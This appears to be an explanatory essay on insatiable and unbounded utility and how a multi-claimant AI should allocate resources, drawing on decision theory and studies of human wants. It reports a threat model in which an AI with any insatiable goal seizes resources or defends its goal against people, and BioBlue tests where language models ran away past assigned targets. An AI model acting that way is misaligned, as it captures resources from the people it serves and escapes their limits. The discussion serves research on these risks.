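# How an AI that serves many people should treat preferences that no amount of resources satisfies

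## What makes a preference insatiable?

An AI system that acts for many people has to divide resources among them, such as computing time, money, land and its own attention. Some of their preferences are satiable, meaning that a finite amount of resources satisfies them fully. For example, a hiker who needs two liters of water for the day gains nothing from having ten. Other preferences are insatiable, meaning that more resources are always better, however much the holder already has. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible to exist has an insatiable preference, because they would always prefer that there be one more.

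Insatiable preferences can cause trouble for an agent that tries to serve everyone by adding up how satisfied people are and aiming for the largest total. If a claimant (any person, group or AI system whose preferences the agent has to take into account) always wants more, it can keep adding to that total long after everyone else has stopped. Whether this is a problem, and how bad it gets, depends on what "always wants more" means. The phrase covers several mathematical properties that often occur together but don't have to.

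### What the numbers in a utility function mean

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome a person might face, with higher numbers for outcomes the person likes better. When nothing is uncertain, only the order of the numbers matters, so scores of 1, 2 and 3 for three meals carry the same information as 1, 50 and 1,000.

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made utility numbers more informative. Their main step, according to HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory*, was to start from preferences over lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with stated probabilities. If a person's preferences over lotteries meet a few consistency conditions, then there is a utility function whose probability-weighted average ranks every lottery the way that person does. For example, an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture chapter values an even chance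 of 10 or nothing at ½u(10) + ½u(0).

The utility numbers come from a person's choices. Suppose 0 units of a resource have a utility of 0 and 100 units have a utility of 1. If the person finds a sure 10 units exactly as good as a 30 percent chance of 100 units and a 70 percent chance of none, then 10 units have a utility of 0.3.

The 0 and the 1 in that procedure were arbitrary, and any other pair would have worked. *Expected Utility* (Denti, 2015) goes through the proof that if U represents someone's preferences over lotteries, so does V = αU + β for any positive α and any β, and no other function does. Utility is usually compared to temperature, because a reading in Celsius or Fahrenheit depends on where somebody put the zero and how large they made the degree. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook, points out that an arm, by contrast, is four times as long as a pencil whatever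 ruler is used.

Adding the same number to the utility of every outcome doesn't change which gambles a person prefers, but it is easy to forget the outcome of getting nothing. *Quick puzzle about utility functions under affine transformations* gives an example in which vanilla ice cream has utility 3, chocolate 8, and no ice cream 0. The person prefers a 50 percent chance of chocolate, worth 4, to vanilla for certain. Adding 4 only to vanilla and chocolate appears to reverse this preference, because vanilla is then worth 7 and the gamble 6. When 4 is also added to no ice cream, the gamble is worth 8 and the person still prefers it.

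The zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary. Rescaling preserves comparisons of one person's gains, such as whether going from 0 to 10 units of a resource adds more utility than going from 10 to 20, and by what factor. But it can change comparisons between people. If we multiply one person's utilities by a thousand, that person makes the same choices as before, but a sum over several people may come out quite differently. An agent that wants to add utilities therefore needs a common scale that the individual utilities don't provide.

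### Unsatisfied, unbounded, linear

Four functions of an amount x are enough to distinguish the relevant properties. Each is scaled to have a slope of 1 at zero, so the first small amount of the resource counts the same in all four. The logarithm is the natural one. The last column gives the guaranteed amount that the holder would find exactly as good as a coin flip between 100 units and nothing.

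| Utility function | Utility of 10 units | Utility of 100 units | Slope at 50 units | Sure amount as good as the coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(x, 20) | 10 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 − e^(−x) | 0.99995 | just under 1 | about 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.69 |
| log(1 + x) | 2.40 | 4.62 | 0.02 | 9.05 |
| x | 10 | 100 | 1 | 50 |

The function min(x, 20), the smaller of x and 20, is satiable. Its holder values each of the first 20 units equally and places no value on any beyond that.

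If utility is 1 − e^(−x), every extra unit of x increases it, so the preference is insatiable, yet utility never exceeds 1. A function with such a ceiling is bounded. People tend to overlook this case because "always wants more" seems to imply "could gain without limit".

The function log(1 + x) is unbounded, so enough resources will raise it above any given number, though reaching 100 takes roughly 10⁴³ units. It also has diminishing returns, since each unit adds less than the one before. A linear preference, given by the function x, has no diminishing returns, so its holder values the millionth unit as much as the first.

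Linear preferences are always unbounded, and unbounded preferences are always insatiable, meaning they never reach full satisfaction. But an unbounded preference need not be linear (for example, the logarithm), and an insatiable one need not be unbounded (for example, 1 − e^(−x)).

The functions 1 − e^(−x), log(1 + x) and x all rank guaranteed amounts identically, because each assigns more value to a larger amount. Choices between guaranteed amounts can therefore show that a preference is insatiable, but only choices involving risk can show whether it is bounded or has diminishing returns. Even then, one gamble may not distinguish two preferences clearly. The satiable holder would swap the coin flip for 10 units, and the logarithmic holder would swap it for about 9. A better test is to offer a choice between a guaranteed 20 units and an even chance of 20 or 100. The satiable holder is indifferent,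 while the logarithmic holder takes the gamble.

Diminishing returns are a common assumption, but they leave open whether value has a ceiling. *A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026), a paper on agents that spread a limited resource over several goals, takes as its first axiom that the first unit spent on a goal is worth more than the thousandth. Both 1 − e^(−x), which has a ceiling, and log(1 + x), which doesn't, satisfy this axiom. The paper arrives at a logarithm by also assuming that changing the unit of measurement shifts total value only by a constant. It links this to compounding, since the long-run growth of an agent that keeps reinvesting what it has depends on the average logarithm of its returns. The paper also acknowledges that replacing this multiplicative axiom with an additive one would have forced a linear function by the same mathematics. So the shape of the curve seems to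 depend a good deal on what the resource is for, and it need not be the same for seed corn as for a pile of identical trophies.

Whether a utility function is bounded matters less than it may appear to when dividing a finite stock (the estate). If the estate is 100 units, every function in the table has a maximum, including the unbounded ones, because nobody can receive more than 100. The division depends on each function's slope over the available range, meaning how much the next unit would add for someone who already holds a given amount. Boundedness does matter for lotteries whose prizes have no limit, where unbounded utilities lead to paradoxes.

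The formal labels "satiable" and "insatiable" can both mislead. A preference that satiates at 10,000 units is satiable by definition, but when only 100 units are available, it is indistinguishable from a linear one. A preference with utility 1 − e^(−x) is insatiable by definition, but 10 units bring it to 99.995 percent of its upper limit.

### Bostrom's galaxies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished resource-satiable from insatiable values in *Superintelligence* (2014), while arguing for sharing widely the gains from AI far more capable than people. Bostrom pointed out that the observable universe, if nobody else lives in it, contains more than one empty galaxy per living human, and that most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies. If so, nearly everyone should favor a deal that guarantees them a share. Bostrom noted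 that this argument works only for resource-satiable preferences. Several prominent ethical theories are not resource-satiable, especially those that add up the good across all lives. A utilitarian would value a billion galaxies a billion times as much as one, because they could hold a billion times as many happy lives. Bostrom described ordinary selfish preferences as "relatively resource-satiable" by comparison.

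The qualifier "relatively" matters here. Bostrom's test compares a sure galaxy with a gamble that also yields one galaxy on average. A person with linear preferences would be indifferent, so a strong preference for the sure galaxy shows that returns diminish, but not that they ever reach zero. Someone with the utility function log(1 + x) would also prefer the sure galaxy by a huge margin, yet would still want a second one. The test identifies people whose preferences flatten early, which is a looser category than satiable in the strict sense and probably the more useful one.

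*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) also uses the looser sense. It argues that a rich enough world could almost fully satisfy many values with a tiny share of its resources. If the world economy grew 50 to 75 times over, for instance, 5 percent of it would give every human an annual income of $40,000. The paper also describes a planner who cares mostly about consumers' taste for meat and very slightly about animals. While the economy is small, this planner permits factory farming because it keeps meat cheap. Once the economy is large enough, the planner starts to discourage the practice. At extravagant levels of wealth, how much the planner cares about animals may hardly matter, as long as the planner cares at all.

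### One insatiable part

That planner has several preferences, as nearly everyone does, and the mixture makes it harder to find or build agents that stop wanting more. *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman, 2010) suggested that if robustly safe AI proved infeasible, developers could still reduce the danger by building systems whose demands for resources are easy to satiate.

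*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues against expecting an AI to have only preferences that can be fully satisfied. A diver who runs out of air will fight to reach the surface, but nobody at the surface hoards oxygen. The wish to make the world better has no comparable stopping point. A person with both wishes is insatiable, because once they have enough air, they can still use whatever resources are left to improve the world. Likewise, an AI with many goals is insatiable if even one of them is. Even a system that wanted only to have a certain car painted red could use more resources to make sure the car was red, or to build defenses that keep anyone from ever painting it blue.

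An agent can be insatiable overall and still have enough of everything that other people want. *Fair Allocation Without Trade* (2012) constructs such an agent in a proof. It starts with an agent whose utility function is satiable and adds one resource that only this agent wants, which makes the function non-satiable. If the agent gets all of the added resource, it ends up with just the amounts of the ordinary resources that it originally asked for.

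Even when an insatiable preference really is for the shared resource, it can be weak beyond some point. Take u(x) = min(x, 20) + 0.001x, which adds a faint linear preference to one that satiates at 20 units. The sum is insatiable and unbounded. If there are 100 units in total, the first 20 give the holder a utility of 20.02 and all 100 give 20.1. The last 80 units therefore add only 0.08, or 0.4 percent of the total. The holder would take them if doing so carried no risk, but to get them would accept at most about a 1-in-250 chance of ending up with nothing.

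How much the faint linear part matters depends on the amount of resources available. At 20,000 units, it is worth as much as the satiable part. If a million units are available, the same agent would give up a guaranteed 20 for a gamble on the full million with a 98 percent chance of leaving it with nothing. A tiny marginal value is therefore reassuring when the total is small, but not when it is cosmic in scale, as in the setting the If Anyone Builds It page discusses.

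Not every insatiable preference behaves this way. In the red-car case, the preference for more resources is much weaker than it looks. If the system is already 99.9 percent sure that the car is red and will stay red, all the resources in the universe can raise its expected satisfaction by at most a tenth of a percent of what a red car is worth to it. The preference is insatiable but bounded, like 1 − e^(−x). The page's reply is that such an AI would still have to give up a little to leave humans alone, so it would need some reason to do it. This seems right for an agent that loses nothing by taking things, but it has much less force where taking things is risky or where someone else decides who gets what.

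### Ana, Ben and Cleo

To compare ways of deciding, suppose an agent has 100 units to share among three claimants, and x is the number of units a claimant receives. Ana has enough at 20 units, so her utility function is min(x, 20). Ben has enough at 60, so his is min(x, 60). Cleo values every unit equally, without limit, so hers is x.

Ana and Ben together want 80, so the estate could satisfy both of them and leave 20 over. Cleo would use all 100, and would use 1,000 if they existed, so no estate is large enough to satisfy all three. On these scales, she gains as much from each unit as Ana gains from her first, however many she already has. This makes her different from the utility monster, a being imagined by the philosopher Robert Nozick that gains more from any resource than others lose by giving it up. The scales are a convention, for the reasons given earlier, and a different convention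 could make Cleo's gains look larger or smaller than Ana's.

The agent can go wrong with Cleo in two opposite ways. One is capture, where a division rule gives a claimant nearly everything because of the shape, scale or size of that claimant's preferences or claims. Cleo gets 100, or 95, only because her curve doesn't flatten. Capture is a particular worry for people who think about digital minds. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses artificial minds that could have superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence.

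The opposite failure is arbitrary dismissal, which means giving a preference little or no weight for a reason the agent doesn't apply to other preferences of the same kind. An agent might satisfy Ana and Ben, decide that a person who can't be satisfied isn't worth trying to satisfy, and leave the last 20 units idle, which makes Cleo worse off without benefiting anyone else.

A bad reason for giving someone less is easier to spot when we compare similar cases. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) propose that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one runs on neurons and the other on silicon. They add that equal status doesn't require equal treatment, because the interests at stake may differ. For example, a life-saving treatment might rightly go to a younger patient over an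 older one who would benefit less. Likewise, giving Cleo less than she wants can't be a failure in itself, since every possible division does that. Suppose she gets 20 units. The agent has dismissed her arbitrarily if it stopped there because it thinks her project is pointless, yet gave Ben everything he wanted for an equally pointless one. Stopping at 20 would not be arbitrary if the agent's reason would also have limited Ben to 20 in her place.

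## Do people and AI systems have insatiable preferences?

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes divided human needs into two classes. People feel absolute needs, such as the need for food, whatever anyone else has. They feel relative needs only if satisfying those needs makes them feel superior to others. Keynes thought absolute needs might soon be met, in the sense that people would rather put their energy into something other than getting richer. He thought relative needs might be insatiable because they rise with the general standard of living.

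Economists call a good positional if its value to the owner depends on what other people have. Suppose two neighbors each want only to have more than the other. If they divide 100 units between them, 51 will satisfy either one completely. If they divide 1,000, it takes 501. A finite amount can always satisfy one of them, but no total is large enough to satisfy both.

If two neighbors are insatiable in this way, and each one's utility is the size of their lead over the other, their utilities always sum to zero, so an agent that adds them up gains nothing by giving either neighbor anything. But if only one of them cares about the lead, that neighbor's utility rises by the same amount with every unit they receive, just like Cleo's.

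### How much money is enough?

Keynes offered no data, but the psychologists Bain and Bongiorno (2022) collected some from 7,860 people in 42 community samples on six continents for *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*. Participants imagined their "absolutely ideal life" and chose a prize in a hypothetical lottery. The prizes ranged from $10,000 to $100 billion, each ten times larger than the last. The largest would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time.

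*How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* (Bain, 2022) used a choice between lottery prizes to keep people from thinking about the long hours, risks or crimes that a fortune might require. Every prize had the same odds, so anyone who always wants more money should have picked the largest, $100 billion. Between 8 and 39 percent did, depending on the country. In 86 percent of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia most chose $1 million or less.

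People who chose the top prize tended to be younger, to live in cities, and to value power, success and independence. They were more common in countries where people accept inequality more readily and focus more on group life. Almost 40 percent of the Indonesian sample chose the top prize, compared with under 20 percent in the UK. A country's level of economic development made no difference.

Taken at face value, these answers show more than diminishing returns. Someone with the utility function log(1 + x) would have taken the $100 billion, since it cost nothing extra. Choosing $10 million over an equally likely $100 million means placing no value on the other $90 million, or even seeing it as a burden.

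The answers may not fully reflect what people want, because participants couldn't win any money and a modest answer may feel more respectable. Choosing the top prize is also an imperfect sign of unlimited wants, since a person who would be content with $20 billion had to choose between $10 billion and $100 billion. The question was about the participant's own ideal life, so participants may have thought less about what money could do for others, and preferences of that kind seem more likely to be insatiable. Bain reports that those who chose the top prize were more likely to say they would use the money to help others, although they didn't rank helping others any higher among their values.

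Even if each person's preferences can be satisfied, people together can want more than there is. Giving $10 million to each of eight billion people would take $80 quadrillion, which is more than 600 years of the world's current output.

Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people’s economic wants insatiable?*, found that people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants on average, and that about a third of people had none. They reanalyzed the full dataset of 11,865 people from a US survey run from 1975 to 1991. The survey listed ten goods, such as a second car or a vacation home, and asked people which they had and which they wanted. The economist Richard Easterlin had earlier used the survey to conclude that wants keep growing as incomes rise, with people still wanting about two more goods than they had.

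A list of ten goods can't show whether people's wants are insatiable, because anyone who owns all ten will appear satisfied even if they now want a yacht. Bain acknowledges this problem in *Is modern economics built on a lie?* and points out that Easterlin's conclusion has it too. For this reason, the reanalysis also used broader questions from the same survey, and only about half of the respondents wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average. Bain reports that a journal editor who rejected the work, a professor of economics, wrote that very few economists believe in literal non-satiation. If so, the dispute is partly about what textbooks should say.

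People also seem to want things other than money in moderation. The Association for Psychological Science's *Around the World, People Have Surprisingly Modest Notions of the Ideal Life* describes a study that asked people in nine countries and regions to rate their ideal levels of happiness, pleasure, freedom and health from 0 to 100, and to say how long they would choose to live if a pill kept them young forever. Most people's ideals fell short of the maximum, and most did not want a very long life, according to the University of Bath.

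### Does happiness level off?

Research on income and happiness seems to support the opposite view. A 2023 paper by Daniel Kahneman, Matthew Killingsworth and Barbara Mellers found that happiness keeps rising with income well past about $60,000 to $90,000 a year (BNN Bloomberg, 2024), the range where Kahneman and Angus Deaton had reported in 2010 that it flattens. Killingsworth had evidence against that plateau, and the three reexamined the question in an adversarial collaboration, a joint project by researchers who disagree (Knowledge at Wharton). The exception is people who are well off but unhappy, whom more money doesn't seem to help beyond a certain income (Fortune, 2025).

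In 2024 Killingsworth extended the comparison to millionaires and billionaires, and found that both groups were significantly happier than people earning over $500,000 a year.

How much this matters for dividing resources depends on how fast happiness rises with income. Studies of income and happiness usually plot income on a logarithmic scale, where a steady rise means that each doubling of income goes with about the same gain in happiness. If that pattern holds, going from $5 million to $10 million a year adds about as much happiness as going from $50,000 to $100,000 but takes a hundred times as much money. The rich would never be fully satisfied, yet an agent that sent money wherever it raised happiness most would send them very little.

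The happiness findings are hard to reconcile with the lottery answers. Extra money was free in the lottery, so anyone who cared only about happiness and expected even slightly more of it from $100 billion should have picked that prize. Perhaps people underestimate how much happier a fortune would make them. Or perhaps a fortune adds less happiness than the correlations in these studies suggest, because cheerful people may be better at getting rich. People may also want things other than happiness, in which case an agent that serves preferences would have to go by what they want, even where more money would make them happier.

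### What people want once they are rich

All of this evidence concerns people with roughly the resources they have today. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill consider a future in which advanced AI has made the people who decide how society goes millions or even billions of times richer. Most people have both self-interested and altruistic preferences, and returns on the self-interested ones usually diminish much faster, so as people get richer, spending on something other than themselves eventually becomes more attractive. With enough wealth, a person can spend nearly everything on even a weak preference if its returns diminish slowly enough.

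For example, suppose someone's utility is 10 log(c) + g, where c is what they spend on themselves and g is what they spend on a cause, both in millions of dollars. Each extra dollar for the cause adds the same utility, while an extra dollar for themselves adds 10/c times as much. They therefore spend their first $10 million on themselves and everything after that on the cause.

| Total wealth | Spent on themselves | Share that goes to the cause |
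|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 million | 0% |
| $20 million | $10 million | 50% |
| $10 billion | $10 million | 99.9% |

This person's preferences are the same in every row. Someone who had only seen them spend $1 million would not know about the cause, and might expect them to be easy to satisfy. So the same claimant can look satiable or insatiable depending on when the agent divides the resources.

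Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is a good argument that most resources will eventually go to whichever preferences have the slowest diminishing returns. They are much less confident that those preferences will be altruistic. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want 2,000 blissful copies of themselves. Others might collect galaxies, build more and more shrines to themselves, or try to own more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival. The desire to outdo a rival is Keynes's second class of needs on a larger scale.

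Moorhouse and MacAskill also describe how such preferences could gain influence even if the people who hold them start out no richer than their neighbors. People who care about the far future as much as the present tend to save and invest more, so over time they come to own a larger share of everything. This may be an advantage for altruists, Moorhouse and MacAskill write, but a patient egoist or ideologue would benefit in the same way. The share of people with insatiable preferences might therefore be a poor guide to the share of resources they control.

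The best evidence against the argument, at least in its optimistic form, comes from the very rich. Moorhouse and MacAskill put total billionaire wealth at about $16 trillion. That wealth would yield $800 billion a year without shrinking, assuming a real return of 5 percent. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6 percent of that yield. Across the population, richer people don't seem to give a noticeably larger share of what they have, and within rich countries they may give a smaller one.

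That counts against the idea that wealth makes people altruistic. It counts less against the idea that wealth brings out insatiable preferences, because the 6 percent figure doesn't show what happens to the rest. A billionaire who reinvests most of it may plan to give later or may want a bigger fortune, and in either case doesn't seem to have had enough. Billionaires also have little wealth compared with the amounts the argument considers. In the example above, if the 10 were raised to 100,000, the person would give nothing to the cause until they had $100 billion.

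### Language models that overshoot

Tests on AI systems have mostly measured whether a system can stop at "enough" when that is its task. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on four simple tasks, each with ten runs of 100 steps. At every step the model chose how much of something to consume or harvest, then received the new state and a numerical reward. Some tasks involved homeostasis, which means keeping a quantity near a target, as the body does with its temperature.

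| Task | What the model should do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest a resource that regrows | Take a steady amount that lets it recover | Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much; GPT-4o mini often took too little |
| Keep one quantity near a target | Correct for random changes | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Keep two quantities near their targets | Correct each one separately | Both models sometimes pushed one far above its target |
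| Build up two quantities with diminishing returns | Keep them balanced | Both models often put everything into one |

In one run of the third task, GPT-4o mini added larger and larger amounts to the second quantity, eventually more than 300 units at a time. That quantity ended almost 11,000 units above its target of 100. The model still kept the first quantity within about ten units of its target, so it hadn't simply lost the ability to do the task. In another run, it did well for about 40 steps before the second quantity started to climb.

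The fourth task allowed at most ten units per step. With log(1 + x) as the value of each quantity, splitting the first ten units evenly is worth 3.58, and putting all ten into one quantity is worth 2.40. Claude 3.5 Haiku started one run with fairly even splits, but from step 11 on it put all ten units into the first quantity at every step, and it ended with totals of 1,076 and 154. A hint about the need for balance improved performance but did not eliminate the failures. In one run with the hint, GPT-4o mini had stopped adding to one of the quantities by step 6.

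It is hard to say how common this is, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose report no overall failure rates. They wanted to illustrate types of failure rather than rank models. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, reports that some runs went well to the end, but models that went off course usually didn't recover. Both models were small ones from 2024, so the results may not carry over to current systems.

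Other tests have found related problems. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) put models in a simulated stock market with an assigned goal, then exposed them to competing goals or had them pursue an intermediate goal for a long time. Every model drifted from its assigned goal to some extent, more often by failing to sell stocks that no longer fit the goal than by making bad purchases. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) notes that in GovSim, a simulation in which groups of language models share a renewable resource, most groups failed to preserve it. But a group can exhaust a resource even if each member would be content with a modest share, because members have little reason to hold back if the others won't.

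### Is overshooting a preference?

The models in BioBlue may have been less like Cleo than like a person who eats a whole bag of chips while watching a film, which doesn't show an unlimited desire for chips. Rewards in the homeostasis tasks fell when a quantity went too far above its target, so a model with an insatiable preference for reward would have stopped increasing the quantity at that point. A preference for consumption also doesn't explain why the models behaved well for dozens of steps first, or why they managed a single quantity without trouble.

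Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer some hypotheses about the underlying mechanism without claiming that any of them is correct. One is that a model increasingly copies its own recent actions instead of following its instructions, so that a few large numbers in a row lead to more large numbers. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* also found that pattern-matching played an important part in goal drift. A second possibility is that training rewards models on a simple weighted sum of several goals. Concentrating on one goal is often good enough under such a sum, and a model might carry that habit over to tasks where it works badly. *BioBlue* leaves open why the runaway behavior appeared only when there were two quantities to manage.

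The researchers first called the behavior a "utility monster", but switched to "runaway optimiser" after a reader objected that they weren't using Nozick's term in its usual sense. Nozick's monster benefits from what it consumes, whereas nothing in these experiments shows that the model benefits from the extra units.

A system would give better evidence of an insatiable preference if it kept choosing more even when that set back its other goals, did so however the choice was worded, and chose consistently between sure amounts and gambles. BioBlue instead tested whether a model can keep to a limit that someone has given it. That ability matters most when the AI divides the resources. A model that drifts in this way might supply Ana and Ben sensibly at first but end up sending everything to Ana long after she has her 20 units, so capture would occur even though neither claimant is insatiable.

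## Is an unbounded utility function coherent?

In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli discussed a coin game now known as the St. Petersburg gamble. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on, with the prize doubling each time. The chance that the first heads comes on flip n is 1 in 2ⁿ and the prize is 2ⁿ dollars, so every possible flip adds exactly one dollar to the expected winnings:

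½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

This sum grows without limit. Someone who values every dollar as much as the first should therefore pay any price to play, even though the game pays $8 or less seven times out of eight.

Bernoulli's solution was to assume that money has diminishing returns. With utility equal to the natural logarithm of the prize, *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (2025) calculates an expected utility of 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, which is the utility of a sure $4. But this works only if the prizes don't grow too quickly. Suppose the prize on flip n is e^(2ⁿ) dollars, so that the first four are about $7, $55, $2,981 and $8.9 million. Their logarithms are 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the expected utility is infinite again. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) traces this observation back at least to Karl Menger in 1934. The same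 problem can arise with any unbounded utility function, because some prize always has a utility of at least 2ⁿ, but not with a bounded one.

An infinite expected value isn't in itself a contradiction, though it may be strange. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) uses an extension of the ordinary number system to give the gamble a definite infinite value, so that a half chance of playing is worth half as much. The harder problem is that the gamble is better than every prize it could give.

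### Christiano's proof

In 2022 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano turned this problem into a short proof that doesn't mention utility functions at all. It uses only a relation between lotteries, where A < B means that B is better than A, and shows that no such relation can have all three of these properties:

- Antisymmetry: A < B and B < A are never both true.
- Unbounded Utilities: there is a baseline outcome X₀ and an endless sequence of outcomes X₁, X₂, X₄, X₈ and so on, each more than twice as good as the one before. In other words, X₁ for certain is worse than a coin flip between X₂ and X₀, X₂ for certain is worse than a coin flip between X₄ and X₀, and so on. X₀ itself is worse than a coin flip between X₀ and X₁.
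- Dominance: take two lists of lotteries in which each entry on the second list is better than the matching entry on the first. If chance picks a position, with the same probabilities for both lists, then drawing from the second list is better than drawing from the first.

Outcomes with utilities of 0, 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on would fit the second property, since a half chance of 3 is worth more than a sure 1.

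We can build a lottery, X∞, that gives a ½ chance of X₀, a ¼ chance of X₁, a ⅛ chance of X₂, and so on. We can then replace each prize with a coin flip that is better than that prize.

| Chance | Prize in X∞ | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | X₀ | coin flip between X₀ and X₁ |
| ¼ | X₁ | coin flip between X₀ and X₂ |
| ⅛ | X₂ | coin flip between X₀ and X₄ |
| 1/16 | X₄ | coin flip between X₀ and X₈ |
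| … | … | … |

Unbounded Utilities implies that every replacement is an improvement, so by Dominance the new lottery is better than X∞. But half of each row's chance goes to X₀, for a total of ¼ + ⅛ + 1/16 + … = ½. X₁ appears only in the first row, with a chance of ¼, X₂ only in the second, with a chance of ⅛, X₄ only in the third, with a chance of 1/16, and so on. These are exactly the chances in X∞, so the new lottery is X∞. So X∞ < X∞, which contradicts Antisymmetry.

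The proof only rearranges probabilities. Rearranging an infinite sum can be illegitimate, but probabilities are all positive and add up to 1, so their order makes no difference. Measuring value with more exotic numbers doesn't avoid the result, because the proof doesn't use numbers to measure value. It also doesn't assume that preferences are transitive.

The proof needs an infinite sequence. If the sequence stopped at X₄, no better prize would be available in exchange in the last row, and there would be no contradiction.

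Giving up Dominance for infinitely good lotteries, on the grounds that they are all equally good or can't be compared, has odd results. For example, a person who already held such a lottery wouldn't care about getting an extra dollar whatever the outcome. Restricting Dominance this way also doesn't help if outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, as Christiano showed with a stronger version of the theorem. That version needs only Weak Dominance, the principle that if every lottery on a list is better than a fixed outcome X, then a random draw from the list is better than X, and likewise for worse.

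The prizes now alternate between good and bad, and each matters more than twice as much as the last. Suppose their utilities are 1, −3, 9, −27, 81 and so on, with chances of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. Multiplying each utility by its chance gives 0.5, −0.75, 1.125, −1.69, 2.53 and so on. The first two add up to −0.25, the next two to −0.56, and every later pair is negative. The lottery is therefore a mixture of smaller lotteries that are all worse than getting 0 for certain. But if we leave the first prize on its own and pair up the rest, we get 0.5, then 0.375, then 0.84, and every later pair is positive. Weak Dominance therefore implies that the same lottery is both worse and better than getting 0 for certain.

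Christiano found it hard to think of a more basic principle to give up than Weak Dominance. He suggested that people committed to unbounded utilities do something more drastic and stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty. He later became somewhat more sympathetic to giving up dominance.

### Sure losses

In 1999 the philosopher Vann McGee argued that someone with an unbounded utility function is also vulnerable, in principle, to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look favorable but together guarantee a loss. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* attributes this to the agent's willingness to pursue outcomes with high utility and low probability.

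A simple Dutch book of this kind uses the coin from the St. Petersburg gamble, with stakes in units of utility:

| Bet | Loses if first heads is on | Wins if first heads is on | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | flip 1: 1 unit | flip 2: 3 units | ¼ |
| 2 | flip 2: 4 units | flip 3: 9 units | ⅛ |
| 3 | flip 3: 10 units | flip 4: 21 units | 1/16 |

The pattern continues forever, and every bet has a positive expected gain. But an agent that accepts them all loses one unit overall, whichever flip is the first to land heads. If the first heads comes on flip 3, the agent wins 9 units from the second bet and loses 10 on the third. With bounded utility, the stakes couldn't keep growing, so nobody could construct the series.

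The agent is certain to lose only if it accepts infinitely many bets, and any finite number of them is a good deal, so the argument is less worrying than it first appears. Russell and Isaacs (2020) also point out in *Infinite Prospects* that in puzzles like McGee's there may be infinitely many strategies, each dominated by another that is sure to do at least as well and might do better. Picking a dominated strategy then doesn't seem especially blameworthy.

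Russell and Isaacs's own example involves only one trade. Lin values money linearly and holds a ticket for a St. Petersburg gamble. A stranger across town offers to exchange it for $100 plus a ticket to a separate but identical gamble. The trip costs $50, so Lin goes. On the doorstep, Lin learns that the stranger's coin has already landed and that the other ticket pays $16. Lin still values the first ticket above any finite sum, including $116, so Lin refuses the trade and goes home $50 poorer. Lin would have done the same whatever the other ticket paid, so staying at home was better in every case.

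Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, if one option is better than another given each possible answer to some question, that option is also better before anyone learns the answer. The economist and statistician Leonard Savage made the version for finitely many answers a foundation of expected utility theory. Russell and Isaacs argue that the main reasons for accepting Savage's version, such as not choosing dominated strategies and not paying to avoid information, apply equally when there are infinitely many possible answers. If that's right, a defender of linear utility can't easily dismiss Lin's troubles as peculiar to infinite cases without weakening the case for maximizing expected utility.

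Russell and Isaacs's principle doesn't quite require bounded utility. It rules out any endless sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the last, but it permits someone to regard a trip to the aquarium as infinitely better than a trip to the park. They also doubt their own conclusion. They describe a Methuselah who would give up a sure dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, if the extension were long enough. The principle forbids these preferences, which seem perfectly sensible to Russell and Isaacs.

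### Ruling out the dangerous gambles

One way to keep unbounded utility is to allow only lotteries with finitely many outcomes. Linear preferences then satisfy all the usual axioms, and none of these contradictions arises. That restriction might be realistic if a finite region of space can hold only finitely many arrangements of matter. But if only finitely many outcomes are possible in total, one of them is the best, so utility is bounded.

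A defender could instead say that infinitely many outcomes are possible but each decision involves only finitely many. Christiano doubted that this would work. When parents decide how to raise a child, their choice affects every decision the child might later face. If there are infinitely many of those, the parents' decision has infinitely many possible outcomes.

A milder restriction allows infinite lotteries so long as the largest payoffs are improbable enough. Suppose each prize of 2ⁿ has a chance of 3 in 4ⁿ rather than 1 in 2ⁿ. The chances still add up to 1 and the prizes still have no limit, but the expected value is only 3. *Utility need not be bounded* describes a similar revision of Savage's axioms that admits unbounded utilities and the better-behaved infinite games.

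Whether an agent can accept this restriction depends on what it believes, and one influential way of forming beliefs makes accepting it impossible. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, de Blanc (2007) considered an agent that treats every computable rule consistent with its observations as a possible description of its environment. The agent gives each rule a positive probability, which can be lower for more complicated rules but can't fall below a minimum that some computable function sets for each rule.

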